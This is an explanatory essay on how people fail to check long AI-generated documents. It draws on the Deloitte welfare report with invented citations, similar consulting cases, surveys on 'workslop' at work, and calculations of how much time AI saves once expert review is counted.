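# Human oversight of long AI-generated documents that no one fully reads

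## Why checking falls behind writing

AI systems built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it, can write a report, a legal brief or a scientific paper in minutes. People then circulate these documents at work, file them in court, publish them or act on their advice. Human oversight means that a person establishes whether the text is right before it has consequences. This is difficult mostly because reading a document takes longer than generating it, and checking it takes longer still. A document's *verification burden* is the time and skill needed to establish whether it is right, no matter who does the checking. When nobody puts in enough of both, the likely result is an *escaped error*, one that is still in the document when someone uses or publishes it.

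A long report can be approved without anyone reading all of it, even when no one lies. Suppose a consultant asks an AI system whether a regional bus company should replace its diesel fleet with electric buses, and gets back 60 pages with a hundred references. The consultant reads the summary, glances at the charts and passes the report to a manager. The manager assumes the consultant wrote the text or at least read it through, so the manager reads only the summary and recommendations before signing. The client sees a signed report from a reputable firm, reads the recommendations and orders the buses. There may be pages that none of the three has read. Reading all 60 would take about two hours, and opening the references at five minutes each would take more than eight. Checking whether the recommendation follows from the evidence would take additional time.

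### Unread reports before AI

Long documents that hardly anyone opens are much older than language models. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, counted the downloads of 1,611 World Bank policy reports from fiscal years 2008 to 2012. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them, just under a third. Almost 40 percent had between 1 and 100 downloads, about 13 percent had more than 250, and only 25 had more than 1,000.

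The press overstated what these figures show. The World Bank's *Of report downloads and impact*, a reply to the coverage, pointed out that the study covered a single database and that the clients who commissioned the reports received them, often by email or on paper. Many of the reports dealt with narrow technical questions and were never meant for a wide audience. The share without downloads therefore measures outside interest, and probably a large share of those 517 reports had readers, though the exact number is unknown.

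More recent United Nations figures look similar. According to the *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the UN Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024. Average length had grown by 40 percent since 2005, and reports to the three main deliberative bodies now run to around 11,300 words. Nearly 65 percent of the year's reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads, while the top 5 percent had at least 5,500. The review acknowledges that downloads alone do not show whether a report was useful. Guterres also told member states, in *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) at an informal meeting of the General Assembly*, that "downloading doesn't necessarily mean reading".

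Still, each of those reports had been read by at least the person who wrote it, even if that was a junior colleague drafting for someone else's signature, so somebody could answer questions about it. In the staff guidance *Using LLMs at Oxide* (2025), Bryan Cantrill of the computer company Oxide describes a social contract of sorts, in which readers presume that the writer did more of the intellectual work than they will have to do. That presumption fails with generated prose, because the person who sends the text may not have read it. If the client asks why the bus report assumes that a battery lasts twelve years, the consultant can't answer, because the consultant didn't make that assumption. A current AI system may well have had a good reason for it, but the consultant doesn't know whether it did.

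### The cost argument

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, works out what follows when that presumption fails. The position paper is about science, but most of its reasoning applies to other long documents. Ma begins by noting that a scientific paper that looked competent used to take expertise, data and a good deal of time. Few people went to that trouble carelessly, so the effort worked as a rough filter before review. Economists call this a costly signal, and Gans, in *Do we like to read what AI writes?*, compares it to advertising, where buyers can infer something from the fact that a seller has spent the money. AI removes most of the effort. Careless and careful authors can now both submit fluent, orderly prose, and a reviewer has to read closely to tell them apart.

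Ma's conclusion depends on three premises: the effort of writing used to act as a filter, AI has made that effort small, and the effort of checking has not fallen to match. If checking had become easier at the same rate, there would simply be more papers and more checks. Even if reviewers work as hard as ever, the system fails once checking all the documents takes more hours than reviewers have. The argument requires only that the effort of writing kept the number of documents down. Ma does not measure how well it filtered out bad work, and it must have been a crude filter, since plenty of bad work took years to write.

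Checking still takes a long time because a reader who wants to know whether a paper's claims hold must find the central ones, locate the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. An author who has thought the matter through holds these connections in mind but writes them out as linear prose, and the reader has to rebuild them. (Ma would have authors record the connections in a separate structured document.) The author does this work once, but every reader who checks has to repeat it. With generated text, Ma adds, the author may have "skipped it entirely", so readers may be trying to recover a line of thought that no person ever had. Suppose that generating the bus report saves the consultant 20 hours, and that 15 people at the client each spend two extra hours working out what it rests on. Together, the two organisations lose ten hours.

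In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) describe the same problem for the person who delegates. They argue that reviewing a 200-line program someone else wrote takes more concentration than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the logic before judging it, while the writer comes to understand it by writing. The effort grows with the length of the work and the depth of its reasoning, since a checker who skips a step can miss an error on which all the later steps depend. Feng and Liu think most errors get in because people skim under a deadline and accept plausible passages when they are tired. Their claim that reviewing is harder than writing is too strong as a general rule, because comparing a quotation with its source takes a minute, however long it took to find the quotation. The claim holds best for chains of inference, where the checker has no shortcut.

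Ma doubts that using AI to check documents will be enough, because a better generator lets one person produce many more documents, while a better checker still has to go through them one at a time. People who profit from volume can also keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the costs of writing and checking for short articles that language models wrote and an AI agent fact-checked with web searches. With the cheapest models, an article cost about a tenth of a US cent to write and an estimated 20 cents or more to check. With more expensive models, checking still cost several times as much as writing. The articles were deliberate misinformation, so the ratio for an honest report could be quite different.

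A client about to buy a fleet of buses could afford to have a machine check the report for 20 cents, or even for a hundred times that price. But the client may not have anyone competent to judge what the machine cannot settle, and how much the machine leaves unsettled depends on the kind of error.

### Kinds of error

A *fabricated source* is a cited work, case or quotation that does not exist. If the bus report cites a trial in another city that nobody ran, anyone with a search engine can discover this in minutes, although a failed search is not conclusive because some real documents are not online. A *misrepresented source* exists but does not contain what the document attributes to it. For example, the report might cite a battery study for winter performance when all the study's tests took place in mild weather. The checker can still find this by looking up the source, but it takes longer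 because they have to open the study and understand the relevant part.

A reviewer can catch a miscopied figure, such as 1.4 million for 4.1 million, by looking it up in the source, but has to redo a calculation to catch an error in it.

*Faulty reasoning* is harder to catch than a wrong number or a fake reference. Suppose a report on switching a bus fleet from diesel to electric includes the purchase price in the cost of the diesel buses but not the electric ones. Every number may be accurate and every reference real, but the cost comparison is still invalid. *Omissions* are the hardest to catch, because the reader has no false statement to look up. If the depot's grid connection cannot charge forty buses overnight and the report never mentions the grid, only a reader who already knows what converting a fleet involves will notice the gap.

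*From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example of a flaw that survives lookup. An AI agent reports that a new method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from 52.3 for the older method, a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores are correct, but the older one comes from a different version of the test, so the difference between them is meaningless. A reviewer who looks up each number finds it confirmed. A reviewer who reruns the new method gets 58.1 again and is, if anything, more confident in the false claim. Someone who compares the two test settings side by side sees the mismatch in seconds. The same problem can arise in any *partial check*, in which a person checks some of a document's claims and judges the whole by the result. For example, confirming a hundred references gives very little evidence that the argument is sound.

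Qian and Ge also divide the work of verification into putting the document into a form that people can check, carrying out the checks, and finding out how far to trust those checks. The third part is easy to forget. A client who hears that the firm "verified all sources" still does not know whether an employee read the sources or only confirmed that the links opened.

Feng and Liu observe that an AI system that draws on real documents invents fewer facts but can still misread what it retrieves or draw the wrong conclusion from correct data. If so, the errors that remain as AI systems improve will probably tend to be the ones that take expertise to find.

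### Trust and sign-off

Nobody can check everything, so people decide how far to rely on the system. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that a person should have corrected or rejected. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Relying too little is also a mistake, since a manager who rechecks every line of a dependable system's work loses the time it saved. The aim is *calibrated trust*, trust that matches how often the system is right on that kind of task. Trust should vary by task because a system that copies figures accurately may still be poor at deciding which figures belong in a comparison.

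People need feedback to learn how reliable their own checking is, and many get little. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described how they had judged a piece of AI-written code. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they described, but it was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. These accounts are recollections, and they concern code, which, unlike a written report, can crash when it is wrong.

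Organisations usually answer such worries by requiring a signature. The danger there is *nominal review*, a sign-off that the organisation records as review although nobody examined the content. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains it with an inequality. Let *V* be the number of documents that arrive in a period, *L* the time one proper review takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. Real review is possible only if

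*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

A manager with ten hours a week for reviewing can check two reports that need five hours each. If the staff start using AI and send eight reports a week, checking them all would take 40 hours. The manager can either leave six unread or give each one 75 minutes, and will probably sign all eight either way.

A more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of faulty reports that get past the manager. If the manager receives *V* reports a week, *p* is the chance that a report contains a serious error, and *d* is the chance that review catches it, the expected number of faulty reports that get through each week is *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). With two reports a week, *p* at 40 percent and *d* at 80 percent, that comes to 0.16. If the AI halves the error rate to 20 percent, but the number of reports rises to eight and hurried review catches only 30 percent of the faulty ones,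 the figure becomes 1.12, seven times as many. These inputs are made up, and less extreme ones would give a less extreme result.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. The best empirical evidence Naito cites for it comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the reviewing load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth.

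That calculation is meant for institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much the public sends them. A manager can tell staff to send fewer reports. One who keeps signing them instead risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails without having had real control over it.

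## Consultants' reports and government policies with invented sources

Clients of large consulting firms pay partly for the assurance that someone competent has checked the work. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid A$440,000 for a report by Deloitte, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms. The 237-page report cited books that do not exist and quoted a judge's words from a court order that did not contain them. The government has since released much of the correspondence, which shows in some detail who could have caught the errors and when.

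### How the invented sources got in

The department hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers, for instance by pausing their payments, when they miss their obligations. Much of the job was comparing the system's code with the law and policy it was supposed to carry out. Deloitte proposed using a tool built on ChatGPT to analyse the code, and the department agreed after an internal assessment.

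Deloitte's staff also used AI for two jobs outside this agreement. The firm described them in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Staff used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the report's footnotes. For the footnotes, they gave it a list of sources and draft citations, and asked it to finish the citations according to a style guide. A language model asked to complete a partial citation may well supply a likely title or page range, whether or not the work exists. For example, the report cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney with the right journal, year and issue, but the wrong title.

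Some traces of apparent chatbot use were visible in the report's references. In the list of those references released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the web address in footnote 133 ends with the department's domain name repeated three times, each followed by "+2". These look like remnants of source labels that somebody copied along with a chatbot's answer.

### Who could have checked

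Deloitte's team had the first chance to catch the errors. According to the September letter, everyone on the team had been trained to review AI output against source materials, and a review before delivery corrected some errors and missed others. But six weeks later, in the apology that Deloitte (2025) sent to the department, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". On either account, nobody looked up a book that six footnotes cited. The report had about 140 references. Looking up all of them at five minutes each would have taken about 12 hours and, even at A$300 an hour, cost less than 1 percent of the fee.

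The department had a chance to catch the invented sources when it reviewed the draft. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the footnotes and references. Nine concerned broken links, some of which led to a "page not found" error, so someone at the department had been checking links. That check could not catch the invented books and articles, because they had no links. The schedule gave Deloitte one day to address the department's comments.

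After delivery, the department paid the final instalment and put the report on its website. Either step would have been a good time to check a few references. The department eventually checked them all, but only after a newspaper asked about them.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading Deloitte's published report. It credited a book on welfare administration to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book, but he knew the people and the field, and as Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, he knew at once that it was either an AI's invention or "the world's best kept secret". He contacted the *Australian Financial Review* after noticing that Deloitte had cited colleagues' books for conclusions inconsistent with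 their work, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*. A consultant or an official could have searched for the title in a minute or two, but would have needed a reason to check that footnote.

The newspaper sent its questions on Friday 22 August, and Deloitte answered the same day. By late afternoon the firm had drafted a press statement admitting that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening it assured the department in writing that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance.

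On 27 August, five days after that assurance, the newspaper asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had raised unlawful welfare debts. The report included a two-sentence quotation from a "Justice Davis", cited to paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and the court order contains neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The case number in the report belongs to an unrelated migration dispute. Deloitte later had to revise its summary of the case on page 58, in the body of the report, so the errors were not confined to the footnotes.

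The department checked the entries for the final report line by line and marked roughly a third of them "review required". Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong year or a missing co-author, but the checker could not find some of the cited works. Three footnotes cited a speech by a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", but the checker could find only a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

The check was also inconsistent. Deloitte had cited one Ombudsman's report five times, each time with the wrong report number. The checker flagged the mistake three times and marked the citation "accurate" the other two times. The checking table also had no column for whether a source supported the sentence that cited it, so a real book cited for something it does not contain could have passed.

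### The refund and the disclosure

On 8 September the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to Deloitte asking it to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the fee. Rishniw argued that this payment depended on a final report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Rishniw also disputed Deloitte's statement to the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors, writing that the firm had never told Rishniw's department that AI was responsible. The letter is in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

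A corrected version went up on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, reported that more than a dozen invented references and footnotes had been removed, along with the quotation from the judge. The methodology section now disclosed the use of AI, but the tool it named was the one for analysing code, which the department had approved. The list of changes in Deloitte's covering letter did not include a disclosure of the two publishing tasks, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance weeks earlier that AI had caused the citation errors.

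Readers of the corrected report were therefore likely to blame the wrong tool, and Rudge seems to have done so. He called the disclosure a "confession" to using AI for "a core analytical task" and thought it confirmed where the false references had come from.

Deloitte prepared the corrected version after what it called a comprehensive independent review, directed by its own chief risk officer. That version still contained errors, and the department replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. By then the partner responsible was leaving Deloitte, according to the *Australian Financial Review*'s *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance had asked every federal agency that had engaged the firm in the past year about the quality of its work. In December 2025 it was still investigating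 whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not change its findings or recommendations, and the department accepted this. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer because an AI had done the core analysis. The false references alone do not prove either view.

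An invented reference shows that a claim lacks the support the document cites for it, but the claim may still be true. The gist of the invented quotation was that officials need evidence before they decide that someone owes a debt. That may well be good law, even though the judge never wrote those sentences.

An invented reference is also evidence about how people produced the document. Somebody accepted a citation without having the source open, and may have worked the same way on pages where mistakes are harder to see. Suppose that one consulting team in ten is careless, that careless teams let an invented reference into 30 percent of their reports, and that careful teams do so in 1 percent. A client who finds an invented reference should then raise the probability that the team was careless from 10 percent to

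(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 77 percent.

The inputs are made up, and the inference from the footnotes to the analysis is weaker if different people worked on each. If a junior employee ran the footnotes through a chatbot after the analysts had finished, the client can learn little about the analysis from them.

Some of the evidence on the welfare report favours Deloitte. The report's main findings concerned software defects, poor documentation and penalties that worsened the effects of system errors, and it based these largely on code, interviews and internal papers. Austaxpolicy reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system separately and found that cancelling people's income support under it had been unlawful. That finding does not depend on Deloitte's footnotes, and it supports the broad conclusion that the system had diverged from the law.

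The individual recommendations are less well supported. Deloitte enclosed a list of replacement references with its letter of 22 August. It replaced the invented Crawford book, which six footnotes had cited at various pages, with a single real chapter that Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on responsibility in the social security system with a real article by Adams on the office of the Information Commissioner. Writers normally read a source before making a claim, but Deloitte already had the claims and within a day found real works by Crawford and Adams to cite for them. If one chapter can replace six different passages of a book, the sentences in the report can't have depended much on any of those passages.

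The Carney article was a harder case because it was real. Deloitte had cited it to support a recommendation about how to structure the software, but the journalist pointed out in an enquiry that the article argued against overly rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and that software made of flexible modules could leave room for human judgement. That may be right, but it is Deloitte's argument, not Carney's, so correcting the title did not give the recommendation the scholarly support that the footnote implied.

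Deloitte's claim is therefore plausible for the broad diagnosis but unproven for the recommendations. To test it, someone outside the firm would have to compare the code with the law again for a sample of the system's 370 or so rules. The department owned the system and hosted the AI tool, so it was well placed to commission that test. The correspondence the department released covers only the references.

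### Other firms, other governments

By November 2025, The Independent, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, had found at least four nonexistent citations in a second Deloitte report, a plan for the province's health workforce. The plan had cost about C$1.6 million and ran to 526 pages, according to Fortune (2025). Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the health department stood by the plan, arguing that its long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staff numbers, which the citations did not affect. This is a better defence than Deloitte's blanket assurance in Australia because it identifies a part that is supposed to stand on its own and that someone could test separately.

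The province was less clearly independent of its supplier, Deloitte, in dealing with the press. In internal emails, communications staff circulated a draft reply that Deloitte had approved, then passed on a "small edit" the firm wanted. The department says it consulted Deloitte only about the timeline. The health minister was not comfortable with the draft and wrote a different one.

A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator, and no accountants had worked on the report. Clients may trust a Big Four firm such as Deloitte because accountants answer to a professional body, but that body had no authority over this report.

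The rest of the Big Four have had similar cases. In a report by EY Canada, 16 of 27 citations reportedly did not exist. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report in which only 5 of 45 citations were reportedly accurate, and PwC had a similar case in July. The EY figure counts only citations that did not exist, while KPMG's inaccurate citations may include real works with the wrong year. The Australian report also looks much worse when all its inaccurate citations are counted, rather than only the invented works.

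Several of these discoveries came from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and so benefits from the publicity. This conflict of interest matters less for claims that a source does not exist, which anyone can check with a search, than for claims that an AI wrote a passage. It also means the cases don't show how common the problem is, because nobody chose the reports at random. The same kind of error appears in court filings and scientific journals.

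Deloitte made a different kind of error in its NZ$435,000 review of staffing at Wellington City Council, in New Zealand. The report, released in November 2025, concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. RNZ later reported in *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles. Council papers also showed an overstatement of NZ$21.5 million, according to the news site News Wire (2026). The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview in September 2026 that AI had written large parts of the report, but did not say which parts. There is no public evidence that AI caused the double counting, which is a mistake people also make without AI.

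Finding the error in Deloitte's headcount required comparing the figure with the council's own staff list, because looking up references would not have exposed it. The council was much better placed to make that comparison than any outside reader.

According to Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, an article on a small AI news site, the report carried a warning that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Cross adds that Deloitte had not offered a refund. In the Australian case, the disclaimer applied to third parties. In a companion statement to the welfare report, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the firm accepted no duty of care to anyone except the government. A warning like Wellington's goes further, because it leaves the client who paid for the advice to verify it. If the council has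 to validate the assumptions before it can act, it should count that work as part of the price.

Wellington ratepayers paid for Deloitte's report. When the city council cut 47 jobs in September 2026, the Public Service Association contrasted the cuts with the money spent on the report (*Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital*, 2026). The union blamed the cuts on budget pressure and did not claim that Deloitte's figures had led to them.

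Governments can also cite invented sources in documents they write themselves, as South Africa did in its draft national policy on AI. In these cases, the government has no supplier to question and no final instalment to withhold. People can still find invented sources while the draft is open to comment, before those sources help to justify a law. But this again leaves the checking to volunteers like Rudge, who have to know the literature and happen to read the right page.

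### What buyers have changed

The Australian government published model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, according to *Legal update no. 327* (2025) from AGS, the government's legal service. The welfare report had not yet appeared, but Deloitte's contract was already almost three months old. Buyers could also choose whether to use the clauses.

The rules became stricter after the scandal. Under a plan for AI in the public service, announced in November 2025, firms on two large panels of pre-approved consultants must state any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The Oberon Review reported that the plan also provides for clauses that make suppliers fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they used AI. According to an email from the Department of Finance to the panels' suppliers, the new templates allow the buyer to refuse the use of AI altogether. If the buyer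 consents, the supplier may use only the AI systems the buyer has approved, must run quality checks on their output and must keep detailed records of their use.

These templates cover the panels, including the one through which Deloitte won the welfare review. In May 2026 the government was still adding AI clauses to its general contract templates, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026). Since 17 November 2025 federal buyers have also had to consider a supplier's ethical conduct when choosing between bids, according to the department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). Newfoundland and Labrador also changed its policy on disclosing AI in procurement, Brake reports.

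The Australian templates probably would not have stopped the welfare report. A department that knew an AI was completing the footnotes would have had a reason to look some of them up. But Deloitte already had a policy of telling clients about AI use, and its staff did not follow it. The firm also wrote, and may have believed, that its staff had reviewed the AI's output. The email's summary of the quality-check clause does not specify how many sources the supplier must open or who confirms this, so a nominal review might satisfy the clause.

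The duty to keep records is probably more useful. With a log of what staff asked the AI to do, the department could have traced the invented footnotes to the citation task within hours. Instead it learned the cause from a letter Deloitte sent to a different department. The department got some of its money back because the original contract tied the last payment to the quality of the final report. A buyer could strengthen that arrangement by holding back the last payment until its own staff have opened a sample of the references.

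## Work passed on to colleagues

An employee who receives a bad report from a colleague usually has to check it, repair it or send it back. The time this takes isn't billed to anyone, and the employee can't withhold payment as a client could. In September 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab published a survey of how often this happens. They called such material *workslop*, meaning AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. A typical example is a long report or a polished set of slides that leaves the thinking to the recipient.

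### What recipients reported

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers. Respondents saw the definition of "workslop" but not the word itself, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). This was sensible because the word is an insult. About 40 percent had received work that fit the definition in the past month, and each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with.

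The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* also reports that respondents classed 15.4 percent of the work they received as workslop. This figure probably covers only the 40 percent who had received any, which would make the share across all workers about 6 percent. If it were an average over everyone, those recipients would have to put the share at almost 39 percent, which seems too high.

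Peers sent 40 percent of the workslop, staff sent 18 percent to their managers, and managers sent 16 percent to their staff. According to BetterUp, 54 percent of managers received some, compared with 38.5 percent of other employees. That fits a manager's job, which includes reviewing other people's work.

Poor work is harder to send back when it comes from a manager. MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity*, describes a project manager whose supervisor sent her poor AI output. She felt too uncomfortable to ask for a better version, so she did the work herself and her other projects suffered. The supervisor presumably never learned of the problem, and so had no reason to check more carefully the next time.

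Recipients also thought less of the senders. About half considered them less creative, capable or reliable, 42 percent trusted them less, and a third wanted to work with them less in future. Some of this may be a reaction to AI rather than to bad work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and colleagues, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the report's quality. An employee who had not used AI had a 68 percent chance of earning their trust, compared with 24 percent for one who had.

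### How two hours became $9 million

The survey's best-known figure is that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees about $9 million a year. The researchers asked recipients how much time they had spent on such work in the past month and multiplied it by their pay, which gave $186 a month for each affected worker. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* then applies the 40 percent:

$186 × 12 months × 4,000 workers ≈ $8.9 million.

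Some press coverage gave the monthly $186 as a cost per employee and left out the word "affected". Multiplying it by all 10,000 employees gives more than $22 million a year.

Even the correct figure is smaller than it sounds, at roughly $900 per employee per year. That is 1 percent of the cost of an employee at $90,000 a year. An AI tool that saved each employee five minutes of an eight-hour day would offset it.

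The calculation also assumes that recipients would have lost no time without AI. Collins, in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that people sent each other poor work long before language models, and that those who send AI slop would probably have sent slop anyway. Alex Liebscher of BetterUp, a member of the research team, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that an instance of workslop takes up about 20 minutes more of the recipient's time than it would have if the sender had not used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the two hours, and the annual cost falls from $8.9 million to about $1.5 million.

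The lower figure is no more reliable than the higher one, because the 20 minutes is presumably also an estimate by recipients. It also depends on the number of documents staying the same. If AI leads people to send reports they would otherwise never have written, the whole two hours is extra work. But the comparison with ordinary bad work is the right one, and BetterUp's headline figure doesn't include it.

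Collins also objects that the researchers asked only about bad AI work that people had noticed. Colleagues had no place to report that AI had helped them receive a clear summary, or receive it a day earlier. The survey therefore can't show whether AI saves a company time overall, and the $9 million is at most an estimate of what bad AI work costs, with no benefits subtracted.

Other gaps make the estimate too low. Recipients who don't notice an error in a report spend no time fixing it, so the $9 million excludes unnoticed errors, which may well be the most expensive kind. If the manager at the bus company had approved the purchase without spotting the flawed cost comparison, they would have reported no workslop.

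Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and colleagues sometimes disguise it. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a paper on how AI hides what people do at work, quotes an employee who removes filler from AI-written reports, swaps in familiar words and might add a grammatical error so that colleagues "know I'm human". Recipients would miss some of these disguised reports and might mistake a colleague's own stiff prose for AI writing, so it's unclear which way the guessing biases the result.

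BetterUp's page about the survey ends by offering the company's coaching platform as a way to turn spending on AI into better performance. The dollar figure is therefore a sales argument as well as a finding, which is a reason to be wary of it. BetterUp's commercial interest doesn't suggest that respondents invented their complaints, and the Stanford lab took part in the research.

### Later surveys

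Most of the follow-up work comes from the same team. In 2026, Liebscher, Lee and colleagues published an academic version, *Workslop*, based on a survey of 962 desk workers. Thirty-eight percent had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, or about an hour and a quarter per employee when averaged over all employees. The paper is probably a more careful analysis of the original survey, not a replication, since 52.7 percent of respondents admitted to sending workslop, which nearly matches the 53 percent BetterUp had already publicised.

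The paper's findings about senders are more useful than its estimate of prevalence. One in ten respondents said that at least half of the AI material they sent to colleagues was poor or unhelpful. Sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged it, or did not feel safe admitting problems at work. These are correlations, but they make simple laziness a less convincing explanation. In a later article for *Harvard Business Review*, members of the team called workslop "a management failure" and blamed unclear orders to use AI and overwhelmed teams, according to Business Report's *The rise of ‘workslop’*.

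BetterUp reports that by March 2026 the team had surveyed nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that 44 percent of the Canadian desk workers had received workslop. The problem therefore extends beyond one country, but repeating the same kind of question still does not show how workslop compares with human work.

An independent figure would be more valuable, but the one in circulation is doubtful. *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla, reports that about 66 percent of workers in an international study had to spend extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output. Lockey and Gillespie's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025) had earlier given the same percentage for employees who use AI at work and have relied on its output without evaluating it. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have turned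 a figure about workers who rely on AI output into one about the colleagues who receive it.

### Counting the review

Claims about how much time AI saves often count only the sender's gain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who use the same model for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. If we measure only the time until the brief is sent, the second analyst seems far more productive, although somebody else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

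On GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic professional tasks, AI saves much less time once expert review and rework are counted. When OpenAI announced the test in 2025, it wrote that the best models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. In the accompanying paper, it also estimated how long the work would take if an expert reviewed each draft and redid the failures. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, the speedup fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

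In Lijo's restatement of the inputs, an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to write a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers treated those drafts as acceptable and the other 61 percent as failures.

| Way of working | Expected minutes per task | Speedup |
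|---|---|---|
| Expert works alone | 404 | 1 |
| GPT-5 writes a draft and nobody reviews it | 4.5 | about 90 |
| Expert reviews one draft and redoes the task if it fails | 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 | 1.12 |
| Expert reviews new drafts until one passes | (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 | 1.39 |
| Expert reviews one draft and every draft passes | 4.5 + 109 = 113.5 | 3.56 |

The lower figures are pessimistic in two ways. A draft can be good enough to use without beating the expert's own version, and an expert who finds one bad paragraph will usually fix it rather than start again. Lijo therefore gives a range for a single draft, from 1.12 up to 3.56 if failed drafts take no effort to repair. But the calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error, and OpenAI's researchers did not measure how many faulty drafts an expert would have let through.

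On these figures, using the model saves time only if more than 28 percent of its drafts pass, since writing and reviewing a draft together take 28 percent as long as doing the task by hand. GPT-5's pass rate was modestly above that. Current models are much better, and if 80 percent of drafts passed, the single-draft speedup would be about 2.1. But an expert who spends 109 minutes on every review can work at most 3.7 times faster, even with a perfect model that writes instantly. Any further speedup has to come from reviewing faster or skipping some reviews.

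Skipping the check may be reasonable for some tasks. In a 2026 test by Lijo, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and made no mistakes. Adding an AI reviewer to part of this work only made it slower and more expensive. But copying nine figures is much easier than a typical GDPval task, and the briefs were known to be correct only because someone had compared all of them with the filings.

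More recent timings of real work also look better for AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. But in a follow-up late that year, programmers from the first study took about 18 percent less time with AI. Only nine had returned, and METR warned that the selection of participants could have distorted the result.

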